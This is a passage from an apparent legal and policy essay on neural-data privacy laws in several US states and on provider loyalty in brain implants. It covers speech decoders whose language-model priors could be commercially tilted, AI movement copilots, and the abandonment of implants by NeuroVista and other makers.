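Colorado defines neural data as information that comes from measuring the activity of the central or peripheral nervous system and that a device can process or help process. The central nervous system is the brain and spinal cord, and the peripheral nervous system is the nerves that connect them to the rest of the body.

The law adds "biological data" to the list of sensitive data, which it defines to include neural data. But biological data must be "used or intended to be used" to identify someone, so the definition may not cover the readings from a headband that estimates attention. The headband's maker doesn't need the readings to identify the wearer, because she has already logged in.

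Victory (2025), in *The "Neural Data" Goldilocks Problem*, applies the condition to neural data and doubts that the law covers many consumer recordings, if any, since companies do not currently identify people by their brain signals. On the other reading, the sentence about neural data brings all of it under the law, whatever its use. The bill's opening declaration supports this second reading, because it lists biological data and neural data as separate additions and attaches the condition only to the first. The legislators also found that neural data always contains information that may link it to a particular person.

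The broader reading fits the legislators' purpose better, because the gap they described was in consumer devices and Victory's reading would leave that gap almost unchanged. But the declaration only explains the law, and a court would apply the definitions. A company could reasonably argue that its attention scores are not sensitive data.

The condition mainly affects whether a company needs consent and whether it must assess the risks of handling sensitive data. Most of Colorado's other privacy rules cover any personal data, which includes an attention score stored under a user's name, however the condition is read. Data that reveals a mental health condition is also sensitive in its own right.

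### The duties in the Colorado Privacy Act

The bill amended the Colorado General Assembly's *Colorado Privacy Act*, which legislators had passed in 2021. The Act puts seven duties on a "controller", the company that decides why and how to process personal data:

- **Transparency:** publish a clear notice of what data it collects, why, and with whom it shares the data.
- **Purpose specification:** state the express purposes of collecting and processing the data.
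- **Minimisation:** collect only what is reasonably necessary for those purposes.
- **Secondary use:** get consent before using data for a purpose that is neither necessary to nor compatible with the stated ones.
- **Care:** take reasonable measures to secure the data.
- **Non-discrimination:** do not process data in ways that break discrimination law.
- **Sensitive data:** get consent before processing it.

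None of these is a duty of loyalty. The Act uses the word "loyalty" only in a passage that lets companies offer discounts to members of loyalty and club card schemes. The duty of care is also much narrower than its name suggests. It concerns only unauthorised access to data, so it would not require that a headband measure attention competently.

Colorado's consent rules are better than the ones Girardi faced in Chile. Accepting general terms of use does not count as consent, and neither does agreement obtained through "dark patterns", meaning screens designed to impair a user's choice. *State Neural Data Laws, Summer 2025* (Spivack and Victory, 2025) adds that under the state's regulations a company must delete or anonymise sensitive data, or make it inaccessible, within a reasonable time after someone withdraws consent. The company must also ask for consent again if the person has not interacted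 with it for 24 months.

A company must write a data protection assessment before it processes sensitive data or does anything else that carries a heightened risk of harm. The assessment weighs the benefits to the company, the consumer and the public against the risks to the consumer's rights. Colorado's attorney general can demand to see it, which gives a public official some of the access that Chile has not clearly given to anyone. However, the company writes the assessment itself, and the Act lets it count its own profit as a benefit, whereas a trustee who weighed his own gain against the risk to a beneficiary would be in breach of duty.

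Only the attorney general and the district attorneys can enforce the Act, so a user cannot sue under it. Civil penalties go to the state.

### How the other states differ

Like Colorado's law, the later laws give neural data extra protection as a category, but they define that category differently, as the table shows.

| State | Nervous system covered | Mental states inferred from other signals, such as breathing | Consent | Who enforces | In force |
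|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado | Central and peripheral | No express exclusion | Required for sensitive data | Attorney general and district attorneys | 7 August 2024 |
| California | Central and peripheral | Excluded | Not required, but users can limit some uses | State privacy agency and attorney general | 1 January 2025 |
| Montana | Central and peripheral | Excluded | Required, and separately for marketing | Attorney general | 1 October 2025 |
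| Connecticut | Central only | No express exclusion | Required, including for sale | Attorney general | 1 July 2026 |
| Vermont (S.71) | Central only | No express exclusion | Required, and the use must also be reasonably necessary | Attorney general | 1 January 2028 |

A definition limited to the central nervous system can exclude some popular devices. Meta's Neural Band is a wristband that picks up electrical signals from muscles and, according to Davis Wright Tremaine, detects an intended movement before anyone can see it. Those signals come from the peripheral nervous system, so the band probably falls outside Connecticut's and Vermont's definitions, even though some users already write messages with it by moving a finger on a table. Broader definitions can cover too much. Victory points out that typing also involves signals from the brain to the hands, and a law that treated every keystroke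 as sensitive neural data would be unworkable.

The exclusions for inferred data create a different gap. Victory argues that estimating stress from heart rate, sweating and speech is functionally no different from estimating it from brain waves, and may reveal more. The Neurorights Foundation nevertheless advises legislators to leave out data from other body sensors, which it regards as much less sensitive. It also reports that attempts to include such data failed in all of the first four states because the industries involved opposed them. This is sensible advice for passing a bill, but it doesn't answer Victory's point, since a user whose stress a company exploits has no reason to care which sensor detected it.

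California's law is weaker than its broad definition suggests. Its extra protection applies only when a business uses sensitive data to infer characteristics about someone, and even then the person can only limit that use; the business doesn't have to ask first. Montana's law has a more basic problem. Legislators added brain data to a genetic privacy law without changing the description of who must comply. Read literally, the law covers only businesses that offer genetic tests or handle genetic data, which few headset makers do. Victory suspects that the legislators kept the old wording by accident.

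Vermont's S.71 is the strictest of the five on how companies use neural data. Governor Phil Scott signed it on 16 June 2026, according to the National Law Review's *Vermont Makes 23* (2026). Under the final text of the Vermont General Assembly's *S.71* (2025), a company may process neural data only with consent and only as reasonably necessary for the purposes for which it collected the data. The law covers companies that handle the sensitive data of as few as 3,000 Vermonters. If a company materially changes its privacy practices for data it already holds, it must notify the people affected and let them withdraw consent. OpenAI's changes to its advertising rules show why this requirement is useful.

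Delaware has since joined these states. Governor Matt Meyer signed House Bill 380 on 2 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Delaware News' *Governor Meyer Signed Historic Data Privacy Legislation, Protecting Delaware Residents and Businesses* (2026). The Future of Privacy Forum's *Updating the Delaware Personal Data Privacy Act* explains that companies will need consent to process neural data and must keep the processing reasonably necessary and proportionate to the purposes they disclose. They may sell sensitive data only if the consumer has agreed and the sale is strictly necessary for something the consumer asked for. Delaware also treats inferences that reveal sensitive categories as sensitive data, which should make it harder to argue that a score derived from a neural recording is less protected than the recording itself.

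These laws do little for two large groups, employees and medical patients. Colorado's Act does not protect people acting as employees, so it would not help a worker whose employer tracks his fatigue through a hard hat. It also exempts health information that hospitals and their contractors hold under HIPAA, the federal medical privacy law. Many people with implants will therefore have to rely on medical law, which protects their confidentiality but was not written to stop a device maker from favouring itself.

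### A headband that knows when to sell

Suppose the student with the focus headset lives in Denver, and its maker is more open than the one in the Chilean example. On a separate screen, the company asked to read her attention "for focus training and to choose when to show you our offers", and she agreed. As before, the readings are accurate and secure, and the company offers her the premium plan when they show that she is tired.

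The Colorado Privacy Act might not apply to the company. It covers businesses that handle the personal data of at least 100,000 Colorado residents a year, or 25,000 if they also make money from selling personal data. Many headset makers would be too small, although visitors to a company's website could count towards the total.

If the Act does apply, the company has probably complied with it. It stated its purposes and got specific consent, and its security is good. The student can opt out of targeted advertising, but the Act defines that as advertising based on her activity across other companies' sites and apps, and expressly excludes ads based on activity within a company's own. She can also opt out of profiling, but only for decisions about matters such as loans, housing, jobs and health care. The ban on dark patterns comes closest to helping her, because it would stop the company from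 waiting until she was tired to ask for her data. But it governs consent to data processing and not purchases, so the company could still wait until she was tired to ask her to buy something.

If the company told the student only about focus training, however, it would need fresh consent to time sales offers, because that use is hard to describe as compatible with the stated purpose. The attorney general could sue if the company had not asked. Colorado's law therefore lets the state act against a company that hides its purpose or forgets to mention it, but a competitor that disclosed the purpose and got her consent could lawfully do the same thing.

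In California, the student could tell a covered business to use her neural data only as an average buyer would reasonably expect. Few people would expect data from a focus headband to be used to identify when they are easiest to sell to, so her request should work. But she would have to know about the practice, or be unusually cautious, to make the request. Montana's law, if it covered the company, would require separate consent for marketing. Connecticut's law would require consent, which she has already given.

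Vermont's law gives her the best argument, because choosing when to sell a subscription is not reasonably necessary for focus training. The company would reply that it listed timing its offers as a purpose from the start, and that using her readings is obviously necessary for that purpose. Cooley's *From Maple to Mind Taps* considers this argument in its advice to neurotechnology companies and treats the outcome as unsettled. A court would have a good reason to reject it. Legislators made necessity a separate requirement from consent, and it would add almost nothing to consent if any disclosed purpose were acceptable. Delaware's test raises the same issue, perhaps more acutely, because it refers to the purposes a company discloses.

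At the federal level, Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair or deceptive practices in commerce. Davis Wright Tremaine describes it as the only federal regulation of consumer neural data. The Act does not require companies to publish a privacy policy or let people delete their data. If the headband company had promised to use her readings only for training, the FTC could call the promise deceptive. It might also argue that the consent screen misled her by leaving out the part about fatigue. To prove unfairness, it would have to show a substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that was not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. The company would answer that she saw the price, received a working product and could have said no.

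So none of these statutes clearly forbids what the company did. A duty of loyalty would, despite the consent screen, because "to choose when to show you our offers" does not disclose that the company picks the moments when she is least able to refuse.

### Proposals to restrict uses as well as data

Vermont came close to adopting a different kind of rule. The Vermont General Assembly's *H.814* (2026), a bill introduced by Representative Brian Cina and colleagues, would have barred manufacturers from letting a brain-computer interface "bypass the conscious decision making" of a user without her written consent to each category of action the device performed. She could have withdrawn consent at any time, and consent that a company obtained by manipulating her brain without her awareness would not have counted. Each violation could have cost up to $10,000, and users would have had the remedies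 available under Vermont's consumer protection law.

This was a strict consent rule, not an absolute ban, and it might not have helped the student. The bill defined a brain-computer interface as a device for interacting with a computer through brain activity alone, which does not clearly cover a headband that only measures attention. She also saw the offer and deliberately accepted it, so the company could say it had influenced her decision without bypassing it.

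Another part of the original bill dealt with disloyalty more directly. It would have prohibited suppliers of mental health chatbots from using people's messages to choose which products to advertise to them or how to present the advertisements. Suppliers that wanted a particular legal defence would also have needed a policy that put users' mental health and safety ahead of "engagement metrics or profit." These provisions amounted to a limited duty of loyalty, though the bill did not call it that. The bill would still have let a supplier use a person's messages to decide whether to show an advertisement for the chatbot itself.

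The House removed all of these provisions and instead passed a statement that Vermont recognises rights such as mental privacy, freedom of thought and protection from unauthorised manipulation of brain activity. It also told the state's Artificial Intelligence Advisory Council to study the subject and report by 15 January 2027. The governor approved the bill on 18 May 2026. In Cooley's words, it had "lost its teeth". It contains no duties for companies, no penalties and no stated way for Vermonters to enforce the rights it recognises.

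Congress has considered starting with a study too. The *Management of Individuals' Neural Data Act of 2025*, or MIND Act, is a bill by the Democratic senators Chuck Schumer, Maria Cantwell and Edward Markey. It would give the FTC a year to report on how to govern neural data and would authorise $10 million for the work. It would place no immediate duties on headset makers, but its questions for the FTC are closer to the student's problem than most of the state laws are. The FTC would have to consider which uses to prohibit even when people consent, and whether to rule out applications designed to manipulate behaviour. It would also have to study data such as heart rate and eye movements when companies use them to infer mental states. Davis Wright Tremaine reported in 2026 that the bill had not advanced and was unlikely to in an election year. Like the Data Care Act, it will lapse in early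 January 2027 if Congress does not pass it.

Some state bills name the uses they would restrict. Cooley (2026) counted nine neural data bills in six states in the first six weeks of 2026. One, Alabama's HB 263, would bar companies from marketing to people based on their neural data. This describes the headband company's conduct exactly, but the bill would let companies depart from at least some of its limits after giving people notice and a chance to object. California's AB 1883 would prohibit employers from using workplace surveillance tools that collect neural data, even if a worker agreed.

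### Whether data rules are enough

There is a good case for the states' approach. An official can check whether a company asked for consent, stated its purposes and wrote an assessment without first deciding what is in a user's interests. Companies can check the same things before they launch a product, which answers much of Khan and Pozen's complaint that loyalty is too vague. These rules also win votes from both parties. California's passed with no votes against and Montana's with one, while the Data Care Act has made little progress in Congress since 2018. The rules can also affect how companies make money. Without mentioning fiduciaries, Cooley warns that Vermont's necessity test could disrupt businesses that planned to license neural data or turn it into advertising insights.

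The weakness of the approach is that it regulates information, when the harm often comes from how a company uses its position. Victory makes part of this criticism and urges lawmakers to be clear about the uses or outcomes that concern them. A ban on marketing based on neural data would follow that advice and protect the student. It would be easier to enforce than a general duty of loyalty, and a legislature worried about vagueness could reasonably start there.

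But a list of banned uses would still miss some disloyal conduct. The headband company might discover that customers cancel their subscriptions once their concentration improves, and so leave an unusually effective exercise out of the programme. A privacy regulator would find nothing to object to, because the company would not have sold or leaked anyone's data or used a reading for a purpose it failed to disclose. The no-conflict rule is aimed at this kind of decision, where a company helps its customers less because helping them costs it money.

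Davis Wright Tremaine suggests that users might argue in court that neurotechnology companies already owe them fiduciary duties, regardless of the terms of service. The firm thinks Colorado's finding about involuntary disclosure reflects the same reasoning. The Colorado Privacy Act does not block such a claim, because it expressly preserves duties that companies have under other laws. The finding would help a user show that she was vulnerable and could not monitor the company, but it would not show that the company had undertaken to serve her. English and Canadian courts require such an undertaking, and an American judge might require something similar. The company would also argue that Colorado's legislators understood the problem and could have imposed a duty of loyalty, but chose to require consent instead.

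## Speech implants that use language models to finish the user's words

The state laws on neural data restrict what a company may do with recordings of someone's brain, but speech implants also raise a question about the words they produce. An implant's software turns an ambiguous recording into a sentence, which listeners take to be the user's own. The software relies partly on a language model, which estimates how likely each word is without using the brain signal. A provider could influence what users say by adjusting those probabilities. No company is known to have done this, but users would find it hard to notice.

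### From attempted speech to a sentence

The fullest account of a speech implant in daily life concerns Casey Harrell, an American with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that gradually paralyses the body. Harrell, known to the researchers as T15, joined their trial in 2023. He could still move his eyes and neck, but strangers could not understand his speech. Card, Wairagkar and colleagues (2024) found in *An accurate and rapidly calibrating speech neuroprosthesis* that, without the implant, people used to his speech could interpret about seven words a minute, and he could type about six with a head-controlled mouse.

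Surgeons at the University of California, Davis, placed four tiny grids of electrodes, 256 electrodes in all, in the part of his brain that controls the movements of speech. Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface*, explain how the system turns his attempts to speak into sentences:

1. Harrell tries to say something, and the electrodes record the firing of nearby neurons. The decoder uses no microphone.
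2. Every 80 milliseconds, a neural network estimates how probable it is that he is attempting each of 39 English speech sounds, or is silent.
3. A language model combines the sounds into likely sequences of words from a vocabulary of more than 125,000. The words appear on a screen as he goes.
4. When he stops, the system reprocesses the whole utterance, and a large language model rescores the candidate sentences. This typically takes just under two seconds.
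5. Harrell can correct the text, rate its accuracy and have a synthetic voice read it aloud. The voice resembles his own before ALS.

The language models matter because similar sounds produce similar brain activity. In their 2024 paper, Card and colleagues found that the decoder tended to confuse sounds that the mouth makes in similar ways. *Brain-to-Language Decoding*, a 2026 survey by Yang, Duan and colleagues, describes a test of three methods for turning recordings of attempted speech into a voice. The method that went through text and a large language model got about 21% of words wrong, as judged by speech-recognition software. A method that went straight from brain signals to units of sound had an error rate above 100%, which is possible because the measure also counts extra words. The methods differed in other ways too, so we can't attribute the whole gap to the language model.

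Accuracy has improved quickly. In 2023, *A high-performance speech neuroprosthesis* reported that an earlier implant got 23.8% of words wrong with a 125,000-word vocabulary. Harrell's implant got 2.5% wrong the following year. Card and colleagues credited a better language model with part of the improvement, and thought doubling the number of electrodes in the speech areas might explain more of it.

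### How the prior can change the word

A simple decoder would choose between words by this rule:

chosen word = the word for which P(signal | word) × P(word) is largest

The likelihood, P(signal | word), is the probability of recording this brain activity if the user were attempting that word. The prior, P(word), is the probability of the word before considering the signal. Maslen and Rainey (2020) explain in *Control and Ownership of Neuroprosthetic Speech* that a language model supplies this prior in a speech implant. Real decoders apply a version of the rule to whole sentences and can give more weight to either the likelihood or the prior.

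In an invented example, a man with a speech implant tries to tell his wife that he wants lunch at a café called Benny's. Another café nearby is called Penny's, and the mouth makes "b" and "p" in almost the same way. His brain signal fits "Benny's" slightly better, with a likelihood of 0.5 against 0.4. The language model at first gives the two names equal priors, but the provider then raises the prior for Penny's to 0.6 and lowers the one for Benny's to 0.4.

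| Priors | Benny's | Penny's | Word chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 | Benny's, with 0.25 of 0.45, or about 56% |
| Tilted | 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 | 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 | Penny's, with 0.24 of 0.44, or about 55% |

The man's brain activity is the same in both rows. Unequal priors aren't wrong in themselves. If he eats at Penny's every Friday, a decoder that reflects this will get his words right more often. But if Penny's has paid for the change in priors, the sentence looks the same and could pass for his own.

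A modest change would be enough. With these likelihoods, the decoder picks Penny's once its prior passes about 56%. If the signal had been clear, with likelihoods of 0.9 and 0.05, the prior would have had to pass about 95%. A modest tilt would therefore mostly affect words with unclear signals, where users already expect mistakes.

The woman with the writing assistant could have rejected the restaurant's name, but this man can't reject a word before it is spoken if his implant speaks at once.

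### Harrell's implant at home

In nearly two years, Harrell used his implant at home for more than 3,800 hours without researchers present. He produced 183,060 sentences at an average of 56 words a minute and kept a full-time job. His care partners spend about 20 minutes each day connecting the equipment, and he can then use it for up to 19 hours without further help.

In tests where he tried to read sentences aloud from a screen, the system got more than 99% of the words right, at about 31 words a minute. He later found it less tiring to mouth the words silently. In tests, this raised his speed to about 50 words a minute but lowered the accuracy to 96.5%.

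His own conversations had no script to check against, so he rated the output himself. He marked 53% of sentences as correct straight away, corrected another 13% and called 26% mostly correct. The remaining 8% or so were wrong. These figures slightly understate the system's accuracy, because he often ran several sentences together and one wrong word kept the whole utterance from counting as correct.

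Some of the mistakes were fluent, as one would expect from software that favours common sequences of words. Harrell rated the sentence "he was also creating a video game for killer whales" only mostly correct, and a stranger could not tell which part he had not meant. If a sponsor's name occasionally replaced a similar word, it would look like another such mistake.

Harrell has some protection that the man in the café example lacks. He sees the text before the voice reads it, and can correct it by looking at buttons on the screen. He can also turn on a privacy mode, which leaves the implant working but stops the system from saving any data, and he can switch a profanity filter on or off. A company that locked such a filter on to protect its reputation would be censoring its users. University researchers run Harrell's system, and they have no advertisers to please. In 2024 they were using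 openly available language models, which outsiders could inspect, whereas a company might keep its model secret.

### When a user accepts a near miss

Checking the text works best if the user knows exactly what he meant to say, and people often don't. Maslen and Rainey point out that speakers usually begin with "hazy intentions". Someone may intend to agree with a friend, or to dispute a point, and find the words only while talking. They call an implant technically accurate if it converts brain signals faithfully at every stage. Semantic accuracy, the match between what the user wanted to say and what came out, is harder to assess because sometimes the user had no finished sentence in mind to compare with the output. They conclude that the most pressing question is whether the user endorses the output as his own.

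That is a sensible test for ordinary errors, but a user might endorse words that the software nudged him towards. Van Stuijvenberg, Samlal and colleagues (2024), in *The ethical significance of user-control in AI-driven speech-BCIs*, suggest that predictions could influence users' thinking. They imagine someone reading a prediction that is close to what he meant, but not quite right, and thinking, "Yes, I guess that's what I meant!" The experiments in which writing assistants shifted people's opinions make this more plausible, although nobody has run the same experiment with implants.

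A user's feeling of having chosen an action is also an unreliable guide to whether they intended it. Scientific American's *Do Brain-Decoding Devices Threaten People's Privacy?* (2025) describes Nancy Smith, who lost the use of her body below the neck in a car crash and later played simple tunes by imagining an on-screen keyboard. Her implant detected her intention to play hundreds of milliseconds before she consciously tried to. She said it felt as if the keys "just automatically hit themselves", even though the intention was hers. In the same article, Matt Angle, chief executive of the implant company Paradromics, raised the opposite possibility, asking whether users who hand over some control to AI will begin to feel that the result was what they had wanted in the first place.

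A provider acting as a fiduciary would have to surrender the payment even if the user endorsed the result. The man who wanted Benny's might say that Penny's is fine, but he can't consent to a payment he doesn't know about.

Accepting the wrong word could also have lasting effects, because Harrell's system uses the sentences he confirms as correct to train later versions of the decoder. The researchers told him to rate strictly, so that he would not accept "cat" for "cats". A less strict user who kept accepting "Penny's" would supply training data that labeled his signal for "b" as "p". One such example among thousands would hardly matter, but a steady pattern might alter the likelihoods as well as the prior, and ending the sponsorship would not fully undo that change.

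### Speech the user meant to keep private

Attempting to speak is tiring for someone with paralysis, so some users would prefer to imagine speaking instead. But an implant that decodes imagined speech might pick up words they never meant to say. Kunz, Abramovich Krasa and colleagues (2025), in *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, studied this risk in four people with implants, including Harrell.

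Researchers found that imagined speech produces a weaker version of the brain activity that attempted speech produces. When two participants imagined saying sentences the researchers gave them, a decoder with a 125,000-word vocabulary got between 26% and 54% of the words wrong. More worryingly, decoders trained only on attempted speech also recognised imagined speech better than chance.

To test whether the decoder could pick up words that participants had not been told to think, Kunz and colleagues asked two of them to count shapes of a particular colour in a grid. The researchers did not tell them to count in words, but the numbers the decoder produced tended to rise as the counting went on. The decoder could produce only numbers in this test, which made decoding much easier. When participants thought freely about something, such as a favourite film quotation, the output was mostly gibberish,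 and the researchers could not decode complete, intelligible sentences.

Speech the user hears can also interfere with decoding. Kunz and colleagues identified which of seven words one participant was listening to with 92% accuracy, compared with 80% for words she was trying to say aloud. Van Stuijvenberg and colleagues warn that an implant might attribute someone else's words to the user.

Kunz and colleagues tried two safeguards. One, for implants that decode attempted speech, was to train the software to treat imagined speech as silence. This was possible because brain activity differs depending on whether a person intends to move. The retrained decoder stayed quiet during imagined speech and decoded attempted speech as well as before, but they tested it only on existing recordings.

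The other safeguard, for implants that decode imagined speech, was a password that the user had to imagine saying to unlock the system. In live tests with one participant, the system correctly detected the password, or its absence, 98.75% of the time. That figure doesn't separate missed passwords, which are a nuisance, from false unlocks, which could expose a private thought.

Both safeguards control what the implant says, but they don't stop the electrodes from recording, and a company that kept the recordings could run a different decoder on them later. Harrell's privacy mode deals with this by saving nothing. A loyal provider would need to offer something similar, and would not keep unintended speech for its own purposes, even if the implant never said it aloud.

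### When a chatbot drafts the reply

Some users choose to let software supply much more of the wording. Bradford Smith, who has ALS, was the third person to receive an implant from Elon Musk's company Neuralink and the first who could not speak. The implant lets him control a computer cursor. In 2025 he invited questions on the social network X, and readers noticed how polished his replies were. He confirmed that he had used Grok, a chatbot from another of Musk's companies. Nita Farahany reports in an essay for CAFE that Smith told a journalist he took responsibility for the content of his replies but had left the drafting to AI.

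Farahany worries that a chatbot could add biases or invent medical details, but she also says that dismissing the replies as "not really him" would rob Smith of agency he had fought to regain. She is right about that, because he chose the tool, and many people who can type use it for the same purpose. He could read a draft before posting it, which makes the chatbot less tightly coupled to him than a decoder that speaks immediately. He has less time to review suggestions in live conversation. Scientific American reports that Grok's suggestions help him speak at a typical conversational speed through a synthetic voice.

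The greater concern for loyalty is that Musk controls Neuralink, Grok and X. Suppose someone asks Smith whether he would recommend the implant, and Grok drafts a warmer answer than he would have written himself. His endorsement would be valuable to Neuralink, and he might let the draft stand because it was nearly right. There is no evidence that this has happened. Smith also asked for Grok's help and presumably knows who owns it, so the case that he accepted the conflict of interest is stronger than it would be for most users. A provider that owed him loyalty would still have to tell him if it had trained the chatbot to favour its products, and could not make the implant work better with its own chatbot to keep him from switching to another.

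Smith has said he would like a more personal language model that is trained on his past writing and reflects his opinions and style. Van Stuijvenberg and colleagues discuss prospective users of speech implants who wanted something similar but feared that such a model might reveal too much about them. A personal model could make the drafts sound more like Smith, but Musk's companies would still have an interest in what he says about them.

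### AI copilots for movement

Software can also complete a user's movements. Engineers at the University of California, Los Angeles, built a system in which the user wears a cap that records brain signals through the scalp, and an AI "copilot" uses a camera to infer what the user is trying to do. UCLA Samueli's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025) describes tests with four people, one of them paralysed from the waist down. They moved a cursor to targets on a screen and used a robotic arm to move four blocks around a table.

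Everyone was faster with the copilot. The paralysed man took about six and a half minutes to finish the block task, which he could not finish without AI. According to *Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces*, a 2026 review, the copilot also made him 3.9 times as fast at reaching targets with the cursor, and he succeeded in 93% of attempts with the arm.

Like the language model, the copilot adds information about what the user probably wants to a weak signal from the brain. In the laboratory the goal was clear because the researchers had set it. In a kitchen with two brands of coffee on the shelf, a copilot could favour one of them whenever the signal was unclear. Maslen and Rainey argue that choosing the goal matters most in controlling a movement, while in speech the user also needs control over the process, because how something is said is part of what it means. On that view, a loyal copilot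 can decide how the arm reaches the coffee as long as the user decides which coffee, but a loyal speech implant must leave more of the process to the user.

### More companies between the brain and the listener

The New York company Synchron makes an implant that sits in a blood vessel beside the motor cortex. Its users select options on a screen by imagining that they are moving a foot. In March 2025, according to CAFE, Synchron and the chip company NVIDIA announced Chiral, which they presented as a foundation model of human cognition. A brain foundation model is a large AI model that developers train on many people's brain recordings and then adapt to particular decoding tasks.

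Synchron's description is ambitious, since its implant mainly detects imagined movements. Maryam Shanechi, an engineer at the University of Southern California who builds such models, told Scientific American that what an interface can decode depends on its training data, which is hard to obtain. But Synchron's chief executive, Tom Oxley, said that deep learning was finding useful signals in what had looked like noise. His researchers can detect an error signal just before a user selects the wrong option. The implant could use that signal to correct the mistake automatically, which would save time. Oxley acknowledged that it would then be acting on the user's behalf, and asked whether it might one day do so without consent.

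Brain data is scarce, which gives the makers of such models a conflict of interest. A user's recordings improve his own decoder, but they also make the general model more valuable, so the company gains by recording more than he needs, possibly including hours when he isn't trying to speak. A fiduciary could use his recordings for the general model only with his informed consent, and that consent would mean little if refusing meant losing his ability to speak.

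In August 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gave Paradromics, a company in Austin, Texas, permission to connect its Connexus implant to users' own laptops, tablets and phones. The company must first complete an agreed testing process but will not then need approval for each device (Shryock, 2026, *FDA expands device compatibility for Paradromics' brain-computer interface*). The implant connects through Convey, the company's software for turning decoded signals into communication and computer control.

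Connexus is still experimental. In June 2026, a participant became the first person to receive it for long-term use. In October, Paradromics announced that the participant was speaking through a synthetic voice, sending texts and making phone calls. David Brandman, one of the researchers behind Harrell's implant, leads the company's trial.

Users benefit from being able to use their own phones, but this also lets other companies' software change a message after the decoder has produced it. A messaging app might suggest a sponsored reply without Paradromics knowing. Responsibility could depend on control, as it does under ERISA, the American pensions statute. The app's maker would be responsible for its own suggestions, and the implant maker for the decoder and for any payment it accepted to steer users towards a particular app.

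### What loyalty would require, and what it would cost in speed

Users of speech implants have a strong interest in speed. Harrell's 56 words a minute is many times faster than he could communicate before, but *A high-performance speech neuroprosthesis* puts natural conversation at about 160. When each sentence takes several extra seconds, the conversation will often move on before the user finishes. Prediction helps by leaving users fewer errors to fix. Van Stuijvenberg and colleagues cite researchers who argue that language models should count as a gain for users rather than a loss, since decoders without them are still so inaccurate. An account of loyalty that ruled out prediction would therefore serve users badly.

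The most important rule is that nobody should be able to pay to influence the decoder or the suggestions it offers. Users lose nothing by this rule, because the language model saves them time only by predicting what they are likely to say, and a sponsor's payment can only make those predictions worse. Labels partly justify the advertisements below ChatGPT's answers, but they are of little use once an implant has spoken a sponsored word aloud. A legislature would have good reason to forbid users from accepting sponsored words in return for a cheaper implant, because they would be agreeing before surgery to changes that they could not identify afterwards.

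Fidelity to the user's intended words is partly a matter of care, as is avoiding accidental bias in chatbots. A provider whose decoder confuses "Benny's" with "Penny's" is careless at worst, unless it leaves the error in place for profit. Protecting unintended speech need not slow users down much, at least with implants that decode attempted speech. When Kunz and colleagues trained a decoder to ignore imagined speech, it lost no accuracy on attempted speech. A password adds a small effort each time the user unlocks the system.

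Loyalty and speed conflict when the implant needs the user's confirmation before speaking. Approving every sentence keeps him in control of what he says, but he loses the rhythm of conversation. Van Stuijvenberg and colleagues suggest letting users switch between settings. Someone getting dressed with a carer's help may want the implant to speak immediately and accept a few mistakes. The same person discussing an operation, or whether to continue life-sustaining treatment, needs to check every word. The researchers also mention a proposal to let users adjust how much weight the language model carries. In the café example, the user would lower that weight so that the implant relied more on the brain signal and less on the prior.

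A loyal provider would leave these choices to the user and explain what each one does. The default matters too, because fast, fluent speech impresses people in demonstrations and helps sell implants. A company that hid the confirmation setting for that reason would put its sales ahead of the user's control over his own speech. But if a well-informed user prefers speed, loyalty gives the provider no reason to overrule him.

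### How to detect a tilted decoder

The man in the café example could not prove that his implant had changed his words, but an investigator with access to the software could. She could adapt the test for disloyal shopping agents by running the same recorded brain signals through the decoder and changing only which café had paid. If the recordings came from people reading a script, she would also know which words they had intended. Yang and colleagues describe a related check that researchers already use, in which they give a decoder shuffled signals or noise to measure how much of its output comes from sources other than the brain. If a decoder kept producing "Penny's" from noise, the investigator would have reason to suspect that the software favored that café.

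The investigator would have to repeat the test whenever the provider updated the language model, since any update could introduce a tilt. Privacy mode would also make her work harder, because it protects users by leaving no recording, and without one nobody can check what the decoder did with a particular sentence. Users could keep encrypted copies that only they can unlock. Alternatively, a regulator could test each version of the software on recordings from volunteers. This would not expose anyone's private conversations, but it might miss a tilt in a model that the company had personalised for one user.

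## Brain implants whose makers withdrew, and what device regulators require

Tests for a biased decoder are useful only while a company still maintains the implant and is accountable for it. Several makers of neural implants have withdrawn, leaving users with hardware in their bodies that nobody would repair or adjust. Researchers and lawyers call this abandonment. Saver and Saver (2026), in *Neural Implants*, use a definition that experts agreed on after a Royal Society meeting, which describes abandonment as failing to support the medical needs of patients who, through no fault of their own, lack the skill or money to keep an implant working safely.

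### NeuroVista's seizure warnings

The American company NeuroVista made an implant that warned people with epilepsy when a seizure was likely, so that they could take medication or get somewhere safe. Fifteen people whose seizures persisted despite medication received it in a trial at three Australian hospitals. Electrodes on the surface of the brain recorded its electrical activity. A wire down the neck carried the recordings to a unit below the collarbone, which sent data to a handheld device. Software learned each person's patterns before the warnings began.

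For *Embodiment and Estrangement* (2017), Gilbert, Cook and colleagues interviewed six of the 15. Four said the implant had given them more confidence or control, and a fifth mostly ignored it. One woman, Patient 6, said it had seemed "like an alien at first" but later resembled a teddy bear always by her bed. She could bake and shower safely, and make decisions without worrying about what might happen next. She said "It became me" and "with this device I found myself."

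Patient 3 had the opposite experience. She had coped with epilepsy by pretending she did not have it, and a device that was "always beeping and always red" made that impossible. She felt that she had lost control, and she became depressed. She needed to be able to stop using the device, and perhaps to have it removed at someone else's expense, so a duty to keep implants running would not have helped her.

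Six interviews are too few to establish how common either reaction is, but they show that an implant which only gives advice can become part of how someone sees herself. *Do Brain Implants Change Your Identity?* quotes Rita Leggett, who has spoken about the trial under her own name, saying much the same as Patient 6: "We became one."

According to Saver and Saver, NeuroVista went bankrupt partway through the trial, after investors grew worried about the risks and continuing cost. Nobody was left to monitor Leggett's implant or replace its batteries. Her husband offered to buy it, but the company refused, partly because it contained proprietary parts. Surgeons then removed it, although she badly wanted to keep it.

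Gilbert, Ienca and Cook (2023), in *How I became myself after merging with a computer*, followed one participant in a seizure-prediction trial for six years. She gained abilities with her brain implant and suffered lasting trauma after it was removed. The researchers believe hers is the first reported case of its kind, and suggest that the removal may have infringed her rights.

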